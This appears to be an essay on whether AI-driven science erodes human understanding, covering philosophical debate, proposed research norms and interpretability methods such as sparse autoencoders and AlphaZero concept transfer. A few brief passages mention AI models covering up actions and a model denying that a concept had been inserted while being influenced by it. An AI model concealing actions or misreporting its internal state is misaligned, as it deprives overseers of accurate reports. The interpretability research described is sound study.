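Philosophers have extended the dispute to AI. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) argues that modern science needs trust, which is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. A biologist can trust a statistician because the statistician can take responsibility for the analysis. But no accountable person fully understands how an opaque neural network works, so nobody can take full responsibility for it.

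Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen sets the standard for responsibility too high. Parents can't trace what happens in a three-year-old's brain, but they are commonly liable for the damage the child does. Likewise, a developer can take responsibility for a model by designing, monitoring and controlling it to make it reliable. Peters worries that Koskinen's standard would make it easier for AI companies to avoid responsibility, since they could claim that nobody can be fully responsible for a system nobody fully understands.

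Peters also points out that human minds are opaque. Researchers don't know everything that led them to a conclusion, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Scientists cope by checking claims from outside, with replication, reporting rules and training in methods. Peters thinks developers and independent auditors could do the same for AI. The origin of an idea often doesn't matter. Researchers used a neural network to identify abaucin as a possible antibiotic, for example, but laboratory experiments established that it kills bacteria and how.

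Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen's claim that science can handle opacity only through trust between researchers. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by rejecting the last of three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they follow from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

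These arguments make a good case that people can know and use findings they can't explain, but that is compatible with the handover argument. Heidari and Mohseni reply to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but science also aims at understanding. The case for relying on tested results also strengthens premise 2, that people use findings without waiting for an explanation, because it shows they often have good reason to. The rest of the objection is historical. People have long used unexplained results and their understanding has grown anyway, so a defender of the handover argument needs to explain what has changed.

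### What is different about AI

Heidari and Mohseni reply to Hardwig that someone who relies on a human expert relies on a person who understands, and whom others can question and hold accountable. This distinguishes AI from the case of the 99 physicists named on a single paper, any of whom could ask a colleague how the detector worked, but not from ether, which surgeons used in 1846 when nobody could explain anaesthesia.

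Doctors used ether without knowing how it worked, but they learned which doses were safe, and chemists knew what it was and how to make it. Generations of researchers could look for the mechanism using sciences that people understood. An unexplained drug was an exception in a field where people could explain a good deal. If AI systems produced most of the findings in a field, the findings related to an unexplained one might be unexplained too, and researchers would have much less to work with.

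Heidari and Mohseni also consider the more mundane ways scientists lose understanding. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do their statistical software's calculations by hand. In the past, when some people stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to others, such as the engineers who built the tool. The users still judged the results. For example, a doctor whose software reports an average patient height of 17 metres knows something is wrong.

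AI systems can also take over the judging. They can propose a hypothesis, test it, write up the result and review the paper. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* argues that an answer without steps people can survey is fragile, and that at the frontier of research somebody very skilled has to check it. In mathematics this is now only partly true, because Lean can check that the steps are valid without a skilled reader. People still have to judge what the formal statement means and whether the result is interesting. In late 2026 people also still chose most of the problems, as Axiom's staff did with the classification. Research may be heading toward AI running the whole cycle, but that is not yet how most of it is done.

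The number of findings is another difference. Aspirin, ether and lithium arrived decades apart, and doctors had years to learn how each behaved. Suppose each unexplained treatment has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw that its trials missed. The chance that at least one of three treatments is flawed is about 3 per cent, but a thousand treatments would include about ten flawed ones on average, and doctors would have less time to watch each treatment.

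The problem gets worse when a conclusion rests on many unexplained findings. If there are 100 of them, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37 per cent. This doesn't apply to a theorem whose whole proof Lean has checked, but it does apply to chains of predictions in biology or medicine. AI could help by running more tests, but it can't do much to shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

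The number of unexplained findings also matters. Chemists and biologists took most of a century to explain how aspirin works, and that one gap, which Zittrain calls an intellectual debt, did little harm. If AI produced a thousand drugs a year, the same researchers could not study each one as closely. This seems to be the strongest answer to the historical objection, because it holds even if each AI finding is no more mysterious than aspirin was. It depends on AI producing findings much faster than people explain them, as premise 3 claims.

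### If an AI system can answer questions

If an AI system could answer every question about its findings, and people could follow the answers, they would understand the findings and have someone, or something, to question. Peters's point about rationalisation applies here, because people already accept explanations from human experts who don't fully know their own reasons. Peters concedes that researchers can bring their later behaviour into line with the explanation they gave, whereas developers have to do that for current AI systems.

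Accountability would still be missing. Heidari and Mohseni note that current AI systems aren't bound by professional norms and have no reputation at stake, and that a scientific community can't sanction them as it can its members. A human expert who keeps giving false explanations may lose their job, but if an AI system does the same, people can hold only its developer to account.

An AI system that answers questions would not make the number of findings manageable either, because people would still have to ask the questions and follow the answers, even if the system were available all day. If people asked one AI system whether another was right and accepted its answer, they would no longer be judging the findings themselves.

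Someone could go further and count AI systems as members of the scientific community. If a community can understand a vaccine because an immunologist and a statistician each understand part of it, perhaps an AI system could hold some of the parts. Heidari and Mohseni reply that science should aim at *human* understanding, because a society can explain and contest the claims it acts on only if people understand them. Knowledge that can't be passed from an AI system to people doesn't serve that purpose. They do not rule out membership, because communities decide who belongs and who is responsible, and have changed their minds before. A future AI system might have a good case for membership if it took part in the practices by which scientists answer for their claims.

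Heidari and Mohseni's reply partly depends on how they define the aim of science. Someone who values understanding mainly because it helps a community find and correct errors could already count AI systems as useful members, citing the forty-year-old flaw in the classification as an example. Verifying that AI systems share people's aims would weaken this practical reason for human understanding, but their other two reasons, the value of understanding in itself and the need for self-government, would remain. A society whose AI members understood everything might make very few mistakes, but its human members could not contest what it did.

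### The cost of waiting

If surgeons had waited for a full explanation of anaesthesia, they would still be operating on conscious patients. Delaying a new treatment until it can be explained could lead to many deaths. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a treatment would save half of them, 50,000 people die unnecessarily in each year of delay.

Heidari and Mohseni agree that nobody should hold back a treatment that has passed its trials. Their proposals concern what scientists may describe as understood, and a hospital can use a treatment while researchers are still studying why it works.

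This removes the delay, but explaining treatments still takes researchers away from finding new ones. Suppose 100 researchers find ten treatments a year, and a funder moves 20 of them to explaining treatments that already work. If the other 80 keep finding treatments at the same rate, patients get eight new ones a year instead of ten. Some explanations will help researchers find better drugs, as Krenn's explanation of one quantum experiment led to many others, but nobody can count on this. Heidari and Mohseni admit that spending on explanation leaves less money for discovery. They think this is justified for the sake of correcting errors, self-government and understanding itself. Someone who cares only about saving as many lives as possible in the next ten years could reasonably disagree.

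Shalyt and colleagues raise a more radical, provocative possibility, that people should stop trying to follow AI. If AI systems come to use mathematics that they can't explain to people, insisting on human understanding might only slow progress. Shalyt and colleagues also cite a precedent for doing well without a correct explanation. The ancient optics of Euclid and Ptolemy gave useful numerical descriptions of how light behaves, although it rested on a mistaken theory of vision.

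Shalyt and colleagues do not accept the radical view. Revolutions in physics have often started where observations were few or people had misread them, and progress then came from explicit theories. They also point out that if AI systems worked in mathematics nobody could read, people might not notice an important discovery. One possible sign of such a discovery would be a new theory that compresses the data much better than the old one.

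This is a good argument for explicit theories, but a weaker one for human understanding. An AI system might write explicit theories for itself and test their assumptions without any person following them. If AI becomes better at every part of research, people who want to keep human understanding will sometimes have to accept slower progress. Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI will become this capable, so that their argument will still hold when the models improve.

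### Rules for keeping understanding alive

Their compromise lets people use AI widely in research, subject to a test with two parts:

1. **Human understanding.** Researchers should hand a task to AI only if their field can still explain the results, defend them and challenge them on its own, and will not lose the skills this takes.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

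How much researchers can delegate to AI depends on the task. In a systematic review, a survey of all the studies on a question, most of the understanding comes from putting the studies together, so AI can search for them. An ethnographer learns by living among the people in the study, so replacing the ethnographer with AI would change the research. Checking for errors is the easiest work to delegate, as long as the researchers understand what the AI is checking. Students should do more of the work themselves until they are competent. In peer review, AI can check statistics and references, but a named person should understand the main argument and take responsibility for the recommendation.

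Heidari and Mohseni want rules that others can check, so examiners should ask scientists to defend their results without AI rather than police how they used it. The same standard applies to their own paper. Heidari discloses that she adopted the wording of the two-part test from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes. Under that test, this is acceptable if she and Mohseni can defend it themselves.

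People can't apply the test to findings that arrive faster than they can be examined, so Heidari and Mohseni add rules for labelling. A paper that reports an AI-found result should state whether any human can explain why it holds, and anyone who later relies on an unexplained finding should say so. For example, mathematicians have long published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. They can now cite it as a theorem, but under this rule they would add that nobody can yet fully explain the proof. Medicine already uses similar labels. In the United States, the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown.

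A label with only two values is crude, because people can understand a finding to different degrees. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, for instance, explains only part of the argument. Still, the labels would let researchers count how many findings in their field nobody can explain, and decide how many of these they are willing to accept.

In their remaining rules, Heidari and Mohseni want funders to pay for the work of explaining and universities to credit it as research in its own right. They would give priority to findings where a mistake would do serious harm, those that many others depend on, and those that affect how people choose their goals.

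They also allow an emergency exception, under which the research itself can skip the work of understanding. During a deadly epidemic, for instance, researchers could leave both the experiments and their interpretation to AI. A hospital doesn't need this exception to use an unexplained treatment, because the ordinary rules already permit that. The stakes must be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives must make the decision democratically and disclose it. People stay in charge of the goals throughout, and researchers must afterward prioritize explaining the results.

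A democratic decision may be hard to reach during an epidemic, and the exception could become routine if every laboratory called its work urgent. But without such a rule, people would probably take the same shortcuts, but less openly.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), a broader set of principles drawn up by mathematicians, describes proof as giving both certainty and an understanding of why a result is true. They published it in June, after a conference in the Netherlands the previous September. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

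The Leiden Declaration makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of their published work and reserves credit for people. It recommends that mathematicians disclose their tools, and suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that AI systems produce. Alper and colleagues also ask mathematicians to consider whether preserving their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". A delay in pure mathematics usually does far less harm than a delay in medicine, so mathematicians can be stricter. The Riemann proof, which Alpöge released with a short note and no paper, would not meet a rule requiring a human description of the argument.

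Neither set of rules binds the companies that produce many of these results. Heidari and Mohseni say their recommendations are not sufficient for this reason, and the Leiden Declaration acknowledges that mathematicians have no comparable role in corporate decisions. A company can publish a discovery on its own website, or use it in a product without publishing it. Governments can keep discoveries secret, and an amateur with an AI subscription can post a proof without a journal's approval.

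Scientists can still judge how companies behave. By Heidari and Mohseni's standard, a company helps when it releases results openly, with proofs others can check, and funds the work of understanding them. It does harm when it releases results faster than anyone can examine them. OpenAI did some of both in October, when it released 722 manuscripts at once but promised to fund workshops.

Scientists also control some things that companies want, such as publication in respected journals and recognition from prize committees. The Clay Mathematics Institute, for example, can withhold its million dollars until mathematicians understand a proof well enough to accept it. That gives a company a reason to help explain a famous theorem, but the company has much less reason to explain a battery material or a trading strategy, which it can profit from without any scientist's approval.

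## Recovering human-readable concepts from trained models

A model that predicts something better than any existing theory may contain knowledge that the theories lack. If researchers could extract that knowledge, they could check it, teach it and use it without the model. Explanations might then come nearly as fast as findings, which would undercut premise 3 of the handover argument.

People have learned some things from AI just by watching it play. The Go program AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days against itself. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, its developer David Silver says it rediscovered the standard corner patterns people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Top players now study those new patterns and use them in competition. But a player can copy a pattern without knowing why it works, and people can't learn this way from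 a model that analyses DNA, because it plays no games.

As data pass through a neural network, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers search these numbers for patterns that match concepts people recognise. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reported that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the program's activations, even though AlphaZero was trained without human games.

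### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps solve a task, and represented it as a direction, meaning a list with one weight for each activation in a layer.

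The researchers began with two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and collected positions from its games where the two preferred different moves. Choosing well in these positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training. AlphaZero picks a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it had explored and rated lower. If a concept underlies the preferred line, it should be more present there than in the weaker ones.

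Call the activations at step *t* of the preferred line *z*ₜ⁺ and those at the same step of a weaker line *z*ₜ⁻. The researchers looked for the list of weights *v* that solves this problem:

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|

subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*.

Here *v* · *z* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. If a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the total weight small pushes most weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the layer's activations. One of the layers studied has 16,384 activations.

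Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin. Suppose a layer has three activations, which are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 3) in the weaker one, and the margin is 1. The weights (0, ¼, 0) give scores of 1.25 and 0.25, which differ by exactly the margin. Using the third activation instead would take a weight of −½, which is twice as large, so the method picks the second activation.

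Most directions found this way are useless because they describe a single position or something players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished version on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

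The next filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 175 of every 10,000 original concepts would survive both filters. A concept could count as novel by this test even if some player had once thought of it.

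Finally, Schut and colleagues tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles per concept, covering three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

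| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to attack a knight, and retreated it to that square only after Black had pushed a pawn to drive it away. The pawn move leaves Black's king exposed, so the detour helps White even though it looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four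 puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it can't support much more than that. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. The study had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, which could have tested this. Other researchers can't easily repeat the work because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

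The grandmasters showed one part of understanding, the ability to use an idea on a new problem, but explaining the idea was harder. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop move as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends. They acknowledge that this description may not capture the concept fully, and that it may not be clear exactly what the concept's puzzles have in common.

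### Breaking activations into features

The chess researchers found concepts one at a time, starting from positions they had selected. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to break all of a layer's activations into meaningful parts at once.

Researchers developed this approach because single neurons, each of which produces one number in the list of activations, seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several neurons and use each neuron for several concepts.

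A sparse autoencoder approximates the list of activations *x* as a weighted sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Each *d* is a direction that the autoencoder learns in training and then keeps fixed. Each *f* is a weight, zero or greater, that shows how strongly the corresponding feature is present in a given input, and *b* is a constant. There are usually many more features than neurons. During training, the autoencoder adjusts its parameters to make the following as small as possible:

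(squared error of the approximation) + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).

The second term penalises using many features at once, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. As Anthropic puts it, a small set of active features, drawn from a large pool, then "explains" each activation.

For example, a layer might have two neurons and its autoencoder three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a total weight of 7. They also equal 5 times the third direction alone. Training favours this single-feature description because its total weight is lower. To find out what that feature means, researchers look at the inputs that give it the largest weights and see what they have in common.

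Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, is a natural target for this method because people can't read its output the way they read a chatbot's. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, notes that such a model's inputs and internal representations are both in the "language" of DNA. Evo 2 was trained on DNA from all domains of life and can process sequences of up to a million letters. Working with Arc, Goodfire found features in the model that correspond to known biology, such as alpha helices, the spiral stretches found in many proteins. Evo 2's training data contained no protein structures, so the model had learned this feature from a regularity in the DNA that codes for the spirals. Early experiments also suggested that researchers could strengthen or weaken a feature to influence the DNA that Evo 2 generates.

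Biologists already knew about alpha helices, so finding a feature that corresponds to them is a check that the method can recover real concepts. A feature that matches no known concept would be more exciting but much harder to judge, since it could be a discovery, a quirk of the training data or noise from the autoencoder.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in early 2026, reports using a model's features to find something researchers had not expected. The company Prima Mente had trained the model, Pleiades, on human DNA, including fragments that dying cells release into the blood, and on methyl groups, the chemical tags that help control genes. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

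Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so Goodfire's researchers expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation. They first showed that both methylation and DNA fragment length could be read from Pleiades' activations. But information can be present in a network without affecting its predictions, so they trained a sparse autoencoder and traced which features drove the diagnosis. About nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all of them closely tracked fragment length.

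The researchers then tried to do without Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the training data. They used these to build a logistic regression, a model simple enough for a person to read. It reached an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. Similar models based on methylation alone reached 0.55, barely better than guessing. Combining fragment length with the older measures raised the AUC to 0.84.

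With only 25 people, these figures are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fragment-length model runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so its performance could be anywhere from nearly useless to nearly perfect. Goodfire also warns that the features may reflect how people collected the data rather than the disease. For example, if clinics had stored patients' blood longer than other people's, storage might have changed the fragments. The separate study makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. So far, though, the finding is about Pleiades, and the link to Alzheimer's is still a promising hypothesis.

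### Searching for a short formula

Physicists often want an equation, which features don't provide. Symbolic regression, which Vafa's group used on their orbit-predicting network, can search for an equation that fits measurements or a model's predictions.

A typical program starts with building blocks, such as variables, constants and arithmetic operations, and combines them at random into formulas. It compares each formula's results with the target numbers and keeps the best formulas. Then it changes these slightly, perhaps by replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign or swapping parts between two formulas, and repeats the process many thousands of times. It also penalises long formulas.

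Kepler's third law shows how this works. The program has to find each planet's period *T*, the time it takes to orbit the sun, from its average distance *a* from the sun. *T* is measured in years, and *a* in multiples of the Earth's distance from the sun.

| Planet | Distance *a* | Period *T* | *a*² | *a* × √*a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.150 | 0.241 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
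| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 2.323 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 27.07 | 11.87 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 90.95 | 29.45 |

The formula *T* = *a* gives periods that are far too short for the outer planets, and *T* = *a*² gives periods that are far too long. *T* = *a*√*a* gives almost exactly the right periods. Squaring both sides gives *T*² = *a*³, the law Kepler published in 1619.

The penalty on length matters because a long enough formula can fit any data. A polynomial with five coefficients can match all five periods exactly, but at Uranus's distance of 19.19 it gives a period of about 170 years. Kepler's formula gives the correct period of 84 years.

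The number of possible formulas limits how far the search can go. With three symbols and the four operations of arithmetic, there are 864 ways to write a formula with two operations and about 3 quadrillion ways to write one with ten. Many are equivalent, but no program can try them all. Physicists can narrow the search with what they already know, for example by excluding formulas that add a mass to a distance.

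A trained network can help researchers find a formula, because they can use it to predict results for inputs that nobody has measured, or search for a separate formula for each part of the network. But the formula then describes the network, which may not have learned the underlying law. Vafa's group got five conflicting formulas from different samples of solar systems, which showed that the network had not learned a single law of gravity. If the researchers had looked at only one sample and had not known Newton's law, they might have published a strange new formula.

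### Single neurons are easier to read than researchers thought

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder study an approximation of a network instead of the network itself. In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field could often go back to studying neurons. The best known is Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped find the car example that made superposition famous and now thinks that example was misread.

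*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and people do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. When Anthropic rated how interpretable neurons were in a much smaller language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

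Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things until researchers trace how they developed during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A network's architecture also affects how readable its neurons are. Cammarata and others had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early research. After standard improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged, Cammarata could easily interpret at least 99 per cent of the neurons in that layer. Engineers had made those improvements to help networks learn, so in this case the network could become more readable without performing worse.

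Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Someone who expects a neuron to make sense can probably find a theme in almost any list of examples. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by testing whether descriptions of neurons made correct predictions. AI agents wrote the descriptions after experimenting on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a neuron's description, another model was 95 per cent accurate at telling a passage that activated the neuron from random text. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they recovered 73 per cent of the performance that could be restored.

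*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospels, the fourth of which is named after John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in only about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

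A network can have too many neurons for a person to read, even if each one is understandable. Tigges and colleagues found that they could silence the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in one group of neurons and increase the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons to process each token (a word or part of a word), and the largest needed about 286,000. At one minute per neuron, a person would need well over two working years to read the neurons the largest model used for a single token.

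AI agents could do most of that reading and summarise it, but people would then have to rely on the summaries. It is unclear how far these results extend to science, because they come from models of language and images, where people recognise what a neuron responds to. Even if a neuron in Evo 2 responds to a single concept, a biologist shown the stretches of DNA that activate it may be unable to tell what they have in common.

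### How much remains unexplained

Researchers can measure what a sparse autoencoder misses by replacing a layer's activations with its approximation and seeing how much worse the model performs. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that this replacement, using the best autoencoders of the time at just one layer, usually reduced a language model's performance to roughly that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders have improved since then, but what they miss is a particular concern in science, because the rare and subtle patterns that an approximation drops may be the ones that made the model better than existing theories.

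A newer technique from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, looks for activity inside a language model that the model could put into words. It identifies a small, changing set of unspoken words that name the concepts the model is working with. Commenting on this work, Viswanath quotes its finding that the lens accounts for less than a tenth of the overall activity inside Claude. Viswanath then inserted a concept into activity that the lens does not cover in another model, Llama-70B. The model said that nothing had been inserted, but the insertion strongly affected which words it was likely to produce. A separate tool that translates activations into text identified the concept almost every time, so activity that a model can't report may still be readable by other means.

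All these methods work best on concepts for which people already have words. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy from its deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. The deeper layers may contain concepts that players lack, or they may store familiar concepts in a form the test could not detect. Schut and colleagues avoided the need for words by teaching with examples, which was possible because AlphaZero could supply the right answer to every puzzle and the students were among the best players in the world. In biology, an example of an unknown concept might be a list of 500 genes, with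 no known answer to check against.

An explanation can also fit a model's behaviour without being faithful to the real reasons for it. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random parameters and found that common summary scores often could not distinguish the results from those for trained networks. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. Interventions are a better test. If researchers think a feature represents fragment length, they can change that feature alone and see whether the diagnosis changes as it would for longer or shorter fragments. If it does, this confirms only that the feature contributes to the diagnosis, and the model may also reach the same diagnosis in other ways.

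Two leading interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards specific safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work. Lindsey mainly cites urgent safety work, including investigations into why models have misbehaved, so the change doesn't mean that the original goal is impossible, but fewer people are now working towards it. A safety team investigating why a model covered up an action has little reason to study what a genome model has learned about disease.

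### Whether the model is tied to the world

Even a complete explanation of a model does not by itself explain the phenomenon it models. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a neural network is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity.

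Sullivan compares a network that classifies photographs of skin as cancerous or harmless with one that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Both are opaque, but doctors have much independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the skin model can help them understand which moles are dangerous. There is no comparable evidence linking the shape of a face to sexual orientation, and the second network may have picked up on grooming, camera angles or the kind of photograph people choose for a dating site. Explaining how it works would not establish a link between faces and orientation.

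The asthma rule from the pneumonia project illustrates Sullivan's point. Researchers could read the rule, and it described the records accurately, but they needed doctors to explain how it related to the world. The Alzheimer's result is at an earlier stage, since researchers know what the classifier responds to but don't yet know why fragment length is associated with the disease. They need laboratory experiments to find out, and more interpretability research on Pleiades cannot replace them. Chess is easier in this respect because its rules are fully known. If AlphaZero's plan wins against every defence, researchers don't need to test it outside the game.

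But a strong link between a model's predictions and the world is not enough for people to understand a claim well enough to explain why it holds. Thousands of experiments tie AlphaFold's predictions to real proteins, and biologists can use those predictions to explain how a drug fits its target, but not why the protein folds into that shape. How much people need to know about a model's workings depends on the question they want to answer.

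### Models that are readable from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks researchers should often avoid the problem by not building opaque models. Her 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is about high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine and criminal justice, but much of the argument also applies to science.

Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model afterwards because the explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a user can't tell which kind of case they are looking at. An explanation can also match a model's outputs but rely on different information. The workings of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will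 reoffend, are secret. When journalists approximated its scores with a simple formula, the formula included race. Rudin points out that COMPAS itself might not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce similar scores.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate. Rudin and colleagues built a three-rule model that predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. Anyone can see what the rules do, and a defendant can point out if a court has miscounted the offences.

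When data are noisy, many different models usually predict about equally well. If the set of good models is large, it probably includes some simple ones. The readable pneumonia model, which lost little or no accuracy, fits this view.

The case for readable models is strongest when the inputs already mean something, as age and prior offences do. A single pixel or letter of DNA means very little alone, so a model has to combine thousands of them, and people find those combinations hard to read. Rudin has worked on this problem too, with image classifiers that justify their answers by comparing parts of a picture with parts of known examples. But nobody has yet built a readable model that predicts protein structures as well as AlphaFold.

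Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's suggests how researchers could combine the two approaches. Its researchers used Pleiades, an opaque model with 7 billion parameters, to find which of many possible measurements were worth looking at, then built a readable model from 11 of them. Doctors could examine the readable model, and biologists could test each measurement in the laboratory, without having to understand how Pleiades works. But the readable model contains only what the researchers recognised. If Pleiades also uses a pattern they have no name for, the 11 measurements may leave it out.

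## Having AI systems explain and teach their results

Interpretability researchers study a model from the outside, but a language model can also explain its own results and answer questions about them. If these explanations help readers understand the results, a company could publish one with every finding, and explanation might keep pace with discovery. But it is hard to tell whether an explanation has worked, because readers may like one that teaches them nothing.

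In 1988, Donald Michie, who described the human window, suggested judging learning systems by three grades, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) sets out. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as rules or a formula. An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than they would have by studying the data alone. The network that predicted planetary orbits is a weak learner, and a program that finds Kepler's law by symbolic regression is a strong one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems built to do science should aim to be ultra-strong learners.

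Michie's test is demanding because it compares learning from an explanation with studying alone. If people score 70 per cent after reading an explanation and 68 per cent after spending the same time on the examples, the explanation has added almost nothing.

### Experiments with Michie's test

Muggleton and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiments to apply the test, using logic programs, which are short sets of rules. In one example, p holds between X and Y if p1 holds between X and some Z, and between Z and Y. If p1 means "is a parent of", then p means "is a grandparent of". In the first experiment, how well people understood a program depended partly on its complexity and partly on whether its intermediate concepts had meaningful names, since a rule about parents is easier to follow than the same rule about p1.

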